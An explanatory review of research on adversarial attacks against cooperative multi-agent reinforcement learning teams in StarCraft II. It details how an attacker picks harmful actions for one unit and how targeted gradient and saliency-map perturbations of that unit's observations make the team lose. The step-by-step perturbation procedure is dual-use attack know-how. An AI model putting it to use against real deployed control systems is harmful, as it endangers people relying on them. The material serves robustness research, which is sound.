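# Perturbing one agent's observations to defeat cooperative StarCraft teams

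## The StarCraft battles, the QMIX team and what the attacker may change

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs (agents) act side by side and share a single reward. Researchers have proposed such teams for traffic lights, self-driving cars and cellular base stations, where one faulty member could do harm well beyond its own share of the work. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) tested this risk in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They altered the input of one unit in a five-unit team playing StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, and the team's win rate fell from about 99% to zero. Later experiments in the same game have often found smaller falls. They differ in how the teams trained and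 in how much the attacker could alter, both of which matter when comparing the results.

### One battle on 2s3z

The battles come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues published in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). A full game of StarCraft II also involves gathering resources and building an army, but SMAC keeps only the fighting, in small battles where each allied unit has its own agent. On the map 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close quarters. Other map names follow the same pattern, so 5m_vs_6m has five allied Marines against six enemy Marines. The enemy does not learn. The game's built-in controller runs the enemy army with handwritten rules and orders it to attack when the battle starts.

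Each allied Stalker's agent receives information about units within a distance of nine and can order shots at enemies within six, so the Stalker usually has to move before it can fire. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which rebuilds the benchmark without the commercial game, describes the agent's observation field by field. The observation is a list of numbers with a fixed block for every other unit. SMAC fills a unit's block with zeros when that unit is out of sight or dead, so the agent cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one.

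By that description, an observation on 2s3z has 80 numbers. The standard QMIX set-up adds the unit's previous action and an identity code, which brings the network's input to 96 numbers, the total Lin and colleagues give.

| Part of the input on 2s3z | Contents | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Movement | whether the way is clear in each of four directions | 4 |
| Five enemies | for each: whether the unit can attack it, distance, relative x and y, health, shield, two flags for its type | 40 |
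| Four teammates | for each: a flag for "visible", distance, relative x and y, health, shield, two flags for its type | 32 |
| The unit itself | health, shield, two flags for its type | 4 |
| Previous action | one flag per possible action | 11 |
| Identity | one flag per agent | 5 |

Of these 96 numbers, 49 are flags, which are always 0 or 1 in a real battle. The other 47 are measurements, each divided by its maximum. Michalski and colleagues give their range as 0 to 1, but Lin and colleagues give −1 to 1, which allows for the negative values that relative coordinates can take. An attacker who treats the flags like measurements can produce inputs that no battle would contain, such as an enemy whose Zealot flag is 0.4.

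At every step the agent picks one of eleven actions: move in one of four directions, stop, attack one of the five enemies, or do nothing, which SMAC reserves for dead units. A mask marks which actions are valid, so the agent can't attack an enemy that is out of range. In the ordinary game, an idle unit under fire shoots back without an order. Samvelyan and colleagues disabled this behavior for allied units but kept it for enemies. An allied Stalker therefore fights only when its agent orders it to, so an attacker who makes one agent keep walking away takes a fifth of the team's units out of the fight.

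All five agents receive the same reward at each step. It equals the health and shield points that the team has just removed from the enemy, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning the battle. SMAC scales the total so that the best possible score is about 20, though a team can end slightly higher because shields grow back. A team that deals heavy damage and then loses still earns a fair score. In the 2020 attack, for example, the reward fell only by about half while the win rate fell to zero. To win, the team must kill every enemy within the time limit. If time runs out, SMAC counts a defeat, even if some agents have survived by hiding.

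The win rates that Samvelyan and colleagues published for unattacked QMIX teams vary widely by map. For comparison, they ran a handwritten rule that makes the whole team attack the closest enemy until it dies, then the next closest.

| Map | Allied units | Enemy units | QMIX, % won | Handwritten rule, % won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | 99 | 90 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | 70 | 0 |
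| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 69 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 49 | 0 |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 1 | 0 |

Each QMIX figure is the best median across several training runs during the last stretch of training, which biases it slightly upwards. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results consistent with the high figure for 2s3z, with unattacked QMIX teams winning 98.7% of battles on average over six maps, including 2s3z. The map is easy enough that a crude rule wins nine battles in ten, though the rule has the advantage of ignoring the sight limit. If a QMIX team collapses there under attack, the reason is not that it was barely winning before.

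### How QMIX trains the five units

A Q-value is an estimate of how much reward will follow if an agent takes a given action now and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. An agent with good Q-values only has to take the valid action with the highest one. When five agents share one reward, it is hard to work out which agent's action earned it. An agent that learns alone, treating its teammates as part of the environment, does worse, and reached 75% on 2s3z.

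Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, proposed to train the agents together and let them act apart. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Each agent has a network that takes the 96 numbers and produces eleven Q-values, one per action. The network is recurrent: it keeps a memory of 64 numbers from step to step, so its output depends on what the unit observed earlier as well as now. In the standard set-up all five agents share the same weights, and the identity code lets the shared network behave differently for different units.
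2. During training a second network, the mixing network, takes five Q-values (one per agent, for the action that agent took) and combines them into a single estimate for the team, $Q_{tot}$. Its weights depend on the full state of the battle, including units that no ally can see. Small auxiliary networks compute those weights from the state.
3. Training then compares $Q_{tot}$ with a better-informed figure, namely the reward $r$ that the team has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and reduces the squared difference

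$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{u}', s') - Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}, s)\right)^2.$$

$\boldsymbol{\tau}$ stands for the agents' histories of observations and actions, $\mathbf{u}$ for their five actions together, and $s$ for the full state. Primes mark the next step. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.99. The correction flows back through the mixing network into the agents' own networks.

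One rule constrains the mixing network. The team's value must never fall when an agent's own value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a.$$

QMIX enforces this by allowing no negative weights in the mixing network, so if every agent picks the action with its own highest Q-value, the team has also picked the combination with the highest $Q_{tot}$. For five units with eleven actions each, finding the best combination this way means comparing 55 Q-values, instead of the 161,051 combinations that would have to be compared without the rule.

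Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) show a limitation of the rule with a small game in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents each choose A or B. The team's reward is 0 if both choose A, 1 if they choose differently, and 8 if both choose B. B is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so QMIX can represent the game exactly. If the reward for both choosing A rises to 2, A becomes the better reply to A while B remains the better reply to B, and no monotonic mixture of separate values can represent that. QMIX still finds the best pair of actions in this example, but its estimates for the other pairs are wrong. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that some problems have no such factorisation, and that QMIX may misjudge the true team value in them. Training requires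 only the mixture, not each agent's Q-value, to equal the team's reward. Rashid and colleagues note that the separate values are, strictly speaking, utilities, which rank one agent's actions.

After training, the mixing network is no longer needed. Each unit acts on its own network, observation and memory, and units exchange no messages, so nothing in the deployed team compares one unit's view of the battle with another's. During training, each agent takes random actions, in nearly every step at first and in one step out of twenty later on. The agents therefore learn to play alongside teammates that make random mistakes, but not alongside one whose mistakes serve an opponent.

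### Altering a network's input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network gives a wrong output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that these exist because networks behave almost linearly over a surprisingly wide range of inputs, so many small changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large effect.

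A toy case with three features shows the mechanism. Suppose a network scores an action as $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$. The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes as each feature rises, here $(2, -1, 0.5)$. An attacker who wants a higher score and may change each feature by at most 0.1 should raise $x_1$, lower $x_2$ and raise $x_3$, a perturbation of $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$. The score goes up by 0.35. Only the sign of each rate mattered. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

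$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

The perturbation is $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ is the most any one feature may change. $J$ measures the error of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ when the correct output is $y$, and $\nabla_x$ is its gradient with respect to the input. The formula is an approximation because real networks are not linear, but it needs only one backward pass. On images of handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the perturbation raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

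Two measures of perturbation size recur in this literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. In the toy case the perturbation $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L1 norm of 0.3. An attacker with the same L1 allowance but no cap on single features would do better to put all of it into $x_1$, because $(0.3, 0, 0)$ raises the score by 0.6. Its L-infinity norm is three times as large. A limit on L-infinity favours small changes everywhere, while a limit on L1 favours large changes to a few sensitive features. On a 96-number input, an L1 norm of 8 could mean that four features have swung all the way from −1 to 1, or that every feature has moved by about 0.08. These would look very different to anyone inspecting the data, and a result under one norm does not translate directly into the other.

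Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacking agents that play Atari games from screen images. A game has no labelled right answer, so they treated the network's top-ranked action as the right one. For networks that output Q-values, they first converted the values into probabilities, because the choice of the top action has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. On Pong, their attack under an L1 limit instead painted a false ball below the real one. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel out. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), also on Pong, FGSM perturbations were orders of magnitude more effective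 than noise.

An Atari agent of this kind takes in 28,224 numbers (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), while a unit on 2s3z takes in 96. By the linear argument, the effect of a fixed change per feature grows with the number of features, so the same change per feature should have roughly 300 times less effect in StarCraft, other things being equal. Lin and colleagues list the small input among the reasons existing attacks did not carry over directly.

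FGSM as written is untargeted, meaning it pushes the network away from its preferred output without selecting a replacement. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a targeted variant that raises the probability of a label the attacker picks. According to *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), untargeted attacks can lower a reinforcement learning agent's reward, while targeted ones can guide it into specific states. A Stalker pushed off its best action may take its second best, which could be nearly as good, so an attacker who wants the team to lose has reason to choose the replacement action.

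### What the attacker controls

Lin and colleagues let the attacker target one agent, the victim, chosen before the battle begins. In their experiments, the victim is one of the two Stalkers. At every step, the attacker may alter the victim's observation before it reaches the victim's network. The battlefield does not change, so the Stalker keeps its true position, health and weapon. Its teammates still receive true observations, including the Stalker's real position whenever it is in sight. The mask still prevents the Stalker from taking actions the game would refuse. The victim's parameters do not change, but its memory carries traces of each false observation into later steps.

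The teammates' networks are also frozen. They can respond to events within a battle as they were trained to, but they do not learn from one battle to the next that a member has become unreliable. This helps the attacker considerably, because the four teammates and the scripted enemy together behave like one fixed environment.

An attacker with white-box access has the victim network's parameters, which are needed to compute a gradient. An attacker with black-box access can only watch or query the network. Lin and colleagues need only black-box access to learn which actions hurt the team, but their attack on the observation, as they ran it, needs white-box access. They suggest avoiding this by estimating gradients from repeated queries, or by building a copy of the victim and attacking the copy. Huang and colleagues provide some support for the second approach. They found that perturbations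 computed on one Atari network often worked on another trained for the same game, though less well.

Lin and colleagues argue that attacking a single agent is realistic because an intruder in a distributed system may gain access to only one node. This is reasonable, but an intruder who has a node's parameters and can rewrite its input at every step might well be able to command it directly, which would make the perturbation unnecessary. Restricting the attack to observations fits best where the attacker can interfere with a sensor or data feed but has no access to the controls.

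Several studies of SMAC teams use a different attack, in which the attacker controls units' actions directly. The Wolfpack attack of 2025 overrides the actions of one unit and then of the teammates that respond to help it, for a limited number of steps. It cut the average win rate of ordinary QMIX teams over the six maps from 98.7% to 39.4%. Direct control also sets an upper limit on what false observations can achieve, because it lets the attacker choose any valid action at any step, while changing only the observation can produce only the actions that some permitted perturbation makes the victim rank highest.

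## The 2020 attack, step one: learning which action hurts the team

An attacker who can make a Stalker take any of its eleven actions still has to know which one to choose. Lin and colleagues studied this problem separately. In the first half of their work, the attacker controls the victim's actions directly, without changing its observations, which let them compare several ways of choosing a harmful action.

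The choice of action matters because a wrong action may barely hurt the team. Unlike an attack on an image classifier, which only has to produce a wrong label, an attack on a team has to cause wrong actions that lower the reward over the rest of the battle.

### Why QMIX's own team value is a poor guide

QMIX's mixing network combines the five agents' Q-values into $Q_{tot}$, an estimate of the whole team's future reward. Lin and colleagues argue against finding the victim's most harmful action by minimizing $Q_{tot}$. They say that $Q_{tot}$ is inaccurate when an agent misbehaves, and that computing it involves a maximum, which gradient methods can't handle.

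The inaccuracy comes from how QMIX learns. Training pulls $Q_{tot}$ towards the reward just received plus the discounted *maximum* of $Q_{tot}$ at the next step. That maximum is calculated as if all five agents will act as well as possible from the next step on, whatever they did at this one. So the value of "the Stalker steps back" is the value of one step back followed by good play. If a team expects a reward of 20 and loses a single shot by stepping back once, worth perhaps 0.1, then $Q_{tot}$ falls to about 19.9, and the action looks almost harmless. But the attacker will send the Stalker back at every later step too, and the team will lose about half its reward.

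The random actions that agents take during training don't help much either. Late in training, agents act randomly on one step in twenty, so the chance that an agent does so ten times in a row is about one in ten trillion. Battles from the start of training are far more random, but they eventually drop out of the data because Samvelyan and colleagues kept only the latest 5,000 battles for training.

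Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the same reason for distrusting QMIX's value, and train a new estimate on battles that the finished team plays. The monotonic mixing rule can also add errors, even for the best combination of actions. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) describes a game in which QMIX can't raise its estimate for the best combination above −12 without making its estimates for other combinations worse, so training leaves the best one underestimated. All of these errors affect an attacker's predictions of damage if they come from $Q_{tot}$.

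The inaccurate score is a more serious objection than the maximum. As in the Atari attacks, the choice of a top action has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives a gradient method no direction to follow. But a single victim has at most eleven actions, so an attacker can try each one without a gradient, as Lin and colleagues do in one of their methods. Trying every action doesn't correct an inaccurate score, though.

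### Five ways to choose the target action

Lin and colleagues compared three simple rules with two learned policies.

| Rule | Target action at each step | What the attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | any valid action, at random | nothing beyond the list of valid actions |
| Local worst (LW) | the action with the lowest Q-value in the victim's own network | the victim's Q-values |
| QMIX worst | the action that gives the lowest $Q_{tot}$ | the mixing network, the full state and all five agents' Q-values |
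| Optimized worst (OW) | the choice of an adversarial policy trained to minimise the team's reward | practice battles alongside the real teammates |
| Optimized worst with regularization (OWR) | the choice of an adversarial policy whose training also penalises actions the victim ranks far below its favourite | practice battles and the victim's Q-values |

LW needs the least computation of the rules that use any knowledge of the victim. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* credits it to Pattanaik and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017 for single agents. It remains a standard baseline, and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares against LW combined with FGSM on 2s3z, with one Stalker as the victim. LW has the same limitation as $Q_{tot}$, since the victim's Q-values also come from training in which good play follows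 every mistake.

For a QMIX team, LW and QMIX worst should pick the same action. Rashid and colleagues point out that the mixing network preserves each agent's ranking of its own actions as long as the other agents' actions stay fixed. Those actions are fixed at any given step, so the action with the victim's lowest Q-value also gives the lowest $Q_{tot}$. The only exception is a tie, which can occur when the mixing network gives the victim's value no weight. QMIX worst therefore gives the attacker no advantage, even though it needs the full state of the battle. Any difference between the two in the results is mostly noise, which gives a rough idea of how much the numbers vary from one batch of games to the next.

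### Training a policy to lose

OW replaces the forecast with experience. Because the frozen teammates and the scripted enemy act as one fixed environment, the attacker's problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a single agent. The policy should make the team's discounted reward as small as possible:

$$\min_{\phi}\,\left(R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right).$$

$\phi$ denotes the parameters of the adversarial policy, which replaces the victim, and $\gamma$ is again the discount. $R_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, which depends on the state $s_t$, the victim's action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. The teammates' actions have no separate symbol because their fixed networks determine them.

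Lin and colleagues trained this policy with deep Q-learning, the method that QMIX extends to teams. The attacker plays battles with its own Q-network controlling the Stalker, records what happens, and adjusts the network's estimates towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate at the next step. This target also contains a maximum, but over the attacker's own estimates. The value of stepping back therefore assumes that the attacker will keep doing as much harm as possible afterwards. $Q_{tot}$ could not provide this value.

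Black-box access is enough for this, but the attacker needs many battles with the real teammates, or good copies of them, and must control the victim's actions during training. If this is possible only in a simulator, the result depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system. Zhou and Liu also object that the policy is specific to one victim, so an attacker who switches to another unit has to train again.

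The last rule, OWR, anticipates the second half of the attack, where the attacker can only alter what the victim observes. Lin and colleagues noticed that their search for a perturbation sometimes failed when the victim's Q-value for the target action lay far below its Q-value for the action it would normally take. A policy that always demands the most harmful action will then often demand something it can't get. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss. With $Q_{adv}$ for the attacker's Q-network, the loss is

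$$L = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\left(y_t^{b} - Q_{adv}(o_t^{b}, a_t^{b})\right)^2 + \lambda\, d_{diff}^2\right], \qquad y_t^{b} = r_t^{b} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{adv}(o_{t+1}^{b}, a').$$

The sums run over the $B$ items in a training batch and the $T$ steps in each. $Q_{adv}(o_t^b, a_t^b)$ is the attacker's current estimate for the victim's observation and action at that step, and $y_t^b$ is the better-informed estimate that training moves it towards. The first squared term is the ordinary deep Q-learning loss, and OW uses only this term. In the second term, $d_{diff}$ is the difference in Q-value between the target action and the victim's original best action, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this difference.

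To match the objective above, $r_t^b$ has to be the team's reward with the sign reversed. Lin and colleagues describe it only as the reward for the time step, but if it were the team's own reward, the maximum in $y_t^b$ would train the Stalker to help its team. In later work, *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's reward as $-R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the opposite of the team's.

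Suppose the victim's Q-values are 5.0 for shooting, 4.6 for stopping and 2.0 for walking away. The squared differences from the highest-valued action are 0 for shooting, 0.16 for stopping and 9 for walking away. Suppose also that walking away would reduce the team's reward by 1.0 more than stopping would, and that the penalty is subtracted directly from the attacker's gain. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the attacker still prefers walking away, because the extra penalty is only 0.44. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the extra penalty is 1.77, and stopping becomes the better choice. At a critical moment, when walking away would reduce the team's reward by 3.0 more than stopping, the attacker would choose walking away even at the higher $\lambda$. Lin and colleagues wanted this behaviour. In their view, the victim need not take the worst possible action at every step, as long as it does so at the steps that matter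 most.

Lin and colleagues don't specify which network supplies the two Q-values in $d_{diff}$, which matters to anyone rebuilding the attack. Their motivation suggests the victim's network. But that network is frozen, so the penalty for any recorded step would be a constant, and adding a constant to a loss has no effect on training. The penalty affects training only if it is subtracted from the attacker's reward, as in the example, or uses values from the attacker's own network. Both readings are reasonable, and they may lead to different policies.

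Chen and colleagues address the same difficulty without a penalty. Their attacker perturbs the observation during training and receives the reward that follows from the victim's actual response. Choosing an action that the perturbation can't produce brings the attacker no benefit, so the policy can learn to avoid such actions. The policy also picks a new victim at every step. One part of the network selects the unit, and another selects that unit's action given the first choice, which keeps the search smaller than choosing among all pairs of unit and action.

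### What direct control did to the team

Lin and colleagues tested each of the five rules by having it control one allied Stalker on 2s3z for 500 games. The other four units kept their trained QMIX policies.

| Control of the Stalker | Average team reward | Fall in reward | Team win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 20.00 | – | 99.80% |
| Random | 11.10 | 8.90 | 3.40% |
| QMIX worst | 10.58 | 9.42 | 1.41% |
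| Local worst (LW) | 10.52 | 9.48 | 1.00% |
| Optimized worst (OW) | 9.39 | 10.61 | 0% |
| Optimized worst with regularization (OWR) | 9.35 | 10.65 | 0% |

The baseline of 99.80% is 499 wins in 500 games. The paper's abstract gives 98.9% for the unattacked team, and Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference. No whole number of wins out of 500 rounds to 98.9%, so that figure probably comes from another set of games.

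Random control accounts for nearly all of the collapse in wins. A Stalker that picks valid actions at random takes the team from 499 wins to 17. LW reduces that to 5, and the learned policies reduce it to none. Because random actions already lose almost every game, the 0% win rate is weak evidence that the adversarial policy is clever. The learned policies are probably more harmful than LW, since the difference between five wins in 500 games and none in 1,000 for OW and OWR together is unlikely to be luck. But by this measure their advantage is about one game in a hundred.

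Reward leaves more room for a difference between the attacks. Random control lowers reward by 8.90 points, about 84% of the 10.65 points that OWR takes away, and LW achieves 89%. Learning adds 1.13 points over LW for OW and 1.17 for OWR. The 0.04 difference between OW and OWR is smaller than the 0.06 between LW and QMIX worst, two rules that should behave identically, so the penalty made no measurable difference when the attacker had direct control. This is expected, since the penalty is meant to help when the attacker can only perturb the observation.

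SMAC's reward combines damage dealt with bonuses for kills and for victory. In the standard game a Stalker has 160 points of health and shield and a Zealot has 150, so the five enemies on 2s3z have 770 in total. The bonuses for five kills and for victory bring the total to 1,020, which SMAC scales to 20. The victory bonus alone is worth about 3.9 points on that scale, so a team that stops winning loses that much even if it fights as well as before. A gap of 1.17 corresponds to about 60 points of damage, less than half of what it takes to kill one Zealot, which is a real but modest gain for the effort of training a policy.

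Part of the gap between OWR and random control also comes from the games the team won. Under random control the team won 17 games, scoring roughly 20 points in each. In the games it lost, it averaged about 10.8 points, so counting only losses reduces OWR's advantage from 1.75 points to about 1.4.

The table gives one number per rule, with no spread across training runs. Playing 500 games averages out the luck of individual battles, but it doesn't measure how much the outcome depends on the particular QMIX team or adversarial policy. A second team, trained on the same map from a different random start, might rely less on that Stalker.

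An independent test by Guo and colleagues two years later gave a similar result. They took control of the first agent in a QMIX team on 2s3z, also a Stalker, which they call a traitor. They trained it with a recurrent form of deep Q-learning and gave it only its own observation. Over 32 games the team's win rate fell from 96.88% to 0% and its reward from 19.74 to 10.07. The unattacked team lost an average of 0.84 units per game and killed 4.94 of the five enemies. With the traitor it lost 4.97 units and killed 1.34. A team with a reward of around 10 therefore still does a good deal of damage, but spreads it over several enemies and kills only one or two of them. Zero wins in 32 games is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 9%, so the test confirms the collapse but can't rank Guo's traitor against the policies in Lin's table.

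Guo and colleagues ran the same test on teams trained with MAPPO, a method that learns action probabilities directly and doesn't use QMIX's mixing network. The MAPPO team on 2s3z also fell from 100% to 0%, with a reward of 11.59, so the vulnerability to a hostile Stalker on this map isn't limited to QMIX.

They also tested a map with eleven Marines on each side, where a traitor cut QMIX's win rate from 100% to 6.25%, or two wins in 32, and MAPPO's from 100% to 0%. They compare this with the standard SMAC map of ten Marines against eleven, where they say trained teams win almost every game. Ten loyal Marines can thus beat eleven enemies, but ten loyal Marines and a traitor nearly always lose to the same number. This isn't quite a fair test of whether a traitor does more harm than a missing unit, because the ten-Marine team had trained to fight one unit short, while the ten loyal Marines on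 the other map had trained with an eleventh that did its share. A cleaner test would remove one Marine from the eleven-Marine team without further training and measure how often the rest still win. Lin and colleagues' table also has no row for an absent Stalker.

### What the Stalker does

In replays of LW and QMIX worst, the Stalker walks out of the enemy's range of sight and stays hidden, even after the enemy has killed its four teammates. The team then loses when time runs out, with the Stalker still alive. In effect, these simple rules turn a five-against-five battle into four against five, and the fifth unit doesn't even draw enemy fire. The 1% win rate under LW is therefore a fair estimate of how often this team wins when one Stalker leaves the fight at the start.

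The learned policies begin in the same way. Under OW and OWR, the Stalker leaves its team immediately and hides until the enemy has almost defeated the others. Then it walks towards the enemy, and once the enemy can see it, it usually backs away and dies. Lin and colleagues also sometimes saw it lure some of its teammates along, which would do more harm than leaving alone because it takes other units out of the fight. They don't report how often this happened, so it is unclear how much of the extra fall in reward it explains.

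Guo and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence. Their traitor hides behind the team while the others attack normally, then moves forward and dies quickly once the rest are dead. They call this the optimal way to lose the game, and argue that the traitor's behaviour also misleads its teammates into worse decisions. They support the last claim with a replay, but don't measure how the teammates' choices changed.

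The walk into enemy fire is odd because the team has effectively lost by then. Guo and colleagues rewarded the traitor when allies took damage or died, and again when the team lost, so in their version it gained by ending the battle. But SMAC's default team reward ignores allied losses. If Lin and colleagues simply reversed its sign, the last surviving Stalker gained nothing directly by dying, since hiding until time ran out would also have denied the team its victory bonus.

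A possible explanation is that shields grow back. SMAC's public code rewards the team for the size of the change in the enemies' health and shields at each step, whether they fall or rise. While a lone Stalker hides, the surviving enemies recover their shields and the team's score slowly increases. A policy trained to keep the score low does better to end the battle, and the quickest way is to get the Stalker killed. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the learned policy's advantage during the fight itself is smaller than the 1.17 points between LW and OWR, because some of that gap comes from the time after the real fighting was over.

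## The 2020 attack, step two: changing the observation to produce that action

In the second step of the attack, the attacker no longer controls the Stalker directly. LW or a learned policy still picks a target action at every step, but the attacker can change only the 96 numbers that reach the Stalker's network. It has to find a change that gives the target action the highest Q-value among the valid ones. Lin and colleagues first tried the fast gradient method, which works well on images, but on 2s3z it did less harm than making the Stalker act at random.

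### Where the fast gradient method fell short

Under untargeted FGSM, the team still won 28.7% of its battles, compared with 3.4% when the attacker made the Stalker take random actions. An untargeted attack doesn't control which action replaces the best one, so the Stalker may switch from shooting one Zealot to shooting another and keep fighting.

Lin and colleagues then built a targeted version, which they call it-FGSM. It adapts a method by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio that applies FGSM in several steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Instead of the gradient of an error measure, it-FGSM follows the gradient of the target action's own Q-value:

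$$X \leftarrow X + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_X Q_{t}(X)\right).$$

Here $X$ is the observation, $Q_t$ is the Q-value of the target action and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. With LW choosing the target, the team won 7.33% of battles and had an average reward of 11.63. Random actions under direct control did more damage on both measures (3.40% and 11.10). With OW choosing the target, it-FGSM performed poorly because it produced the target action less often.

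The attack also required large perturbations, because the sign function changes nearly every feature by the same amount, regardless of how much the feature matters. The average perturbation had an L1 norm of 20.37, or about 0.21 per feature.

The gradients may explain why this works so badly. Lin and colleagues plot how each action's Q-value responds to each feature at one moment of a battle, when the Stalker had five actions available. The responses to a single feature are often similar across all five actions. They are strongest for the Stalker's own health, which makes sense because a healthier Stalker can expect more reward whichever action it takes. So a perturbation that raises the target action's Q-value tends to raise the others too. For example, if the target is walking away, a perturbation might raise its Q-value from 2.0 to 4.0 but also raise shooting's from 5.0 to 6.5, which leaves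 shooting 2.5 ahead.

Lin and colleagues also considered Carlini and Wagner's method, which finds a perturbation by optimising a smooth loss function. Some SMAC features are constrained (a flag must be 0 or 1, for example), and the attacker would have to write these constraints into the loss. With the method Lin and colleagues chose, the attacker can respect a constraint by leaving the feature out of the search. In their main experiments, though, they searched over all 96 features and treated them as continuous.

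### Scoring features in pairs

Papernot and colleagues introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in a 2016 paper. Papernot also co-authored the StarCraft study. The attack starts from the Jacobian, a table of the gradients of every output with respect to every input feature. The attacker uses this table to compute a saliency map, which scores each feature by how well changing it moves the model toward a chosen target output.

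In the original rule, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a feature scores zero if raising it would lower the target output or increase the other outputs combined. The attacker changes the feature with the best score, then repeats. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a separate map for the features to lower, and the attacker removes each feature from the search after changing it.

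JSMA makes large changes to a few features, while FGSM makes small changes to all of them. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) classifies JSMA as an attack under the L0 norm, which counts the changed features. It reports that JSMA succeeded on 97% of images after changing 4.02% of their features on average. In a 96-number observation, that would be about four features.

On 2s3z the original rule ran into the similarity between actions. A useful feature has to push the target up and the rest down, and Lin and colleagues found few single features that did. They therefore scored features two at a time. The idea of pairs was not new, since the 2016 paper already had a pair version, which *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* calls the more effective of the two. Lin and colleagues modified it so that a single map covers both directions. For each pair of features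 $i$ and $j$ they add up two sums of gradients:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial X_i} + \frac{\partial Q_t}{\partial X_j}, \qquad B_{ij} = \sum_{k \neq t}\left(\frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial X_i} + \frac{\partial Q_k}{\partial X_j}\right).$$

$A_{ij}$ is the rate at which the target's Q-value changes when both features rise together, and $B_{ij}$ is the same rate for all the other actions combined. The score of the pair is then

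$$S[i,j] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_{ij}B_{ij} > 0,\\ -A_{ij}B_{ij} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the direction of the change is the sign of $A_{ij}$. If $A_{ij}$ is negative and $B_{ij}$ positive, the attacker lowers both features, which raises the target and lowers the rest.

At each step of the battle, the full procedure runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of each action's Q-value with respect to each feature of the victim's current observation.
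2. Score every pair of features with the formula above.
3. Take the pair with the highest score and move both features by a step size $\theta$ in the direction given by the sign of $A_{ij}$.
4. Check whether the target action now has the highest Q-value. If it does, pass the altered observation to the victim.
5. If it doesn't, go back to the first step with the altered observation, up to a maximum number of rounds.
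6. If the rounds run out, increase $\theta$ and start again from the true observation, up to a maximum $\theta$.

Lin and colleagues use the name JSMA for the version that keeps $\theta$ fixed and stops after the fifth step. They call the version with the sixth step d-JSMA, where the "d" stands for dynamic.

Suppose feature $i$ has a gradient of +0.5 for the target action and +0.3 for the other actions combined, while feature $j$ has −0.1 for the target and −0.7 for the others. Neither feature works alone, because its two gradients have the same sign, so changing it moves the target and the others in the same direction. For the pair, $A = 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ and $B = 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. These have opposite signs, so the pair qualifies with a score of 0.16. Since $A$ is positive, the attacker raises both features. Raising $i$ increases the target, and raising $j$ more than offsets the increase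 that $i$ causes in the others.

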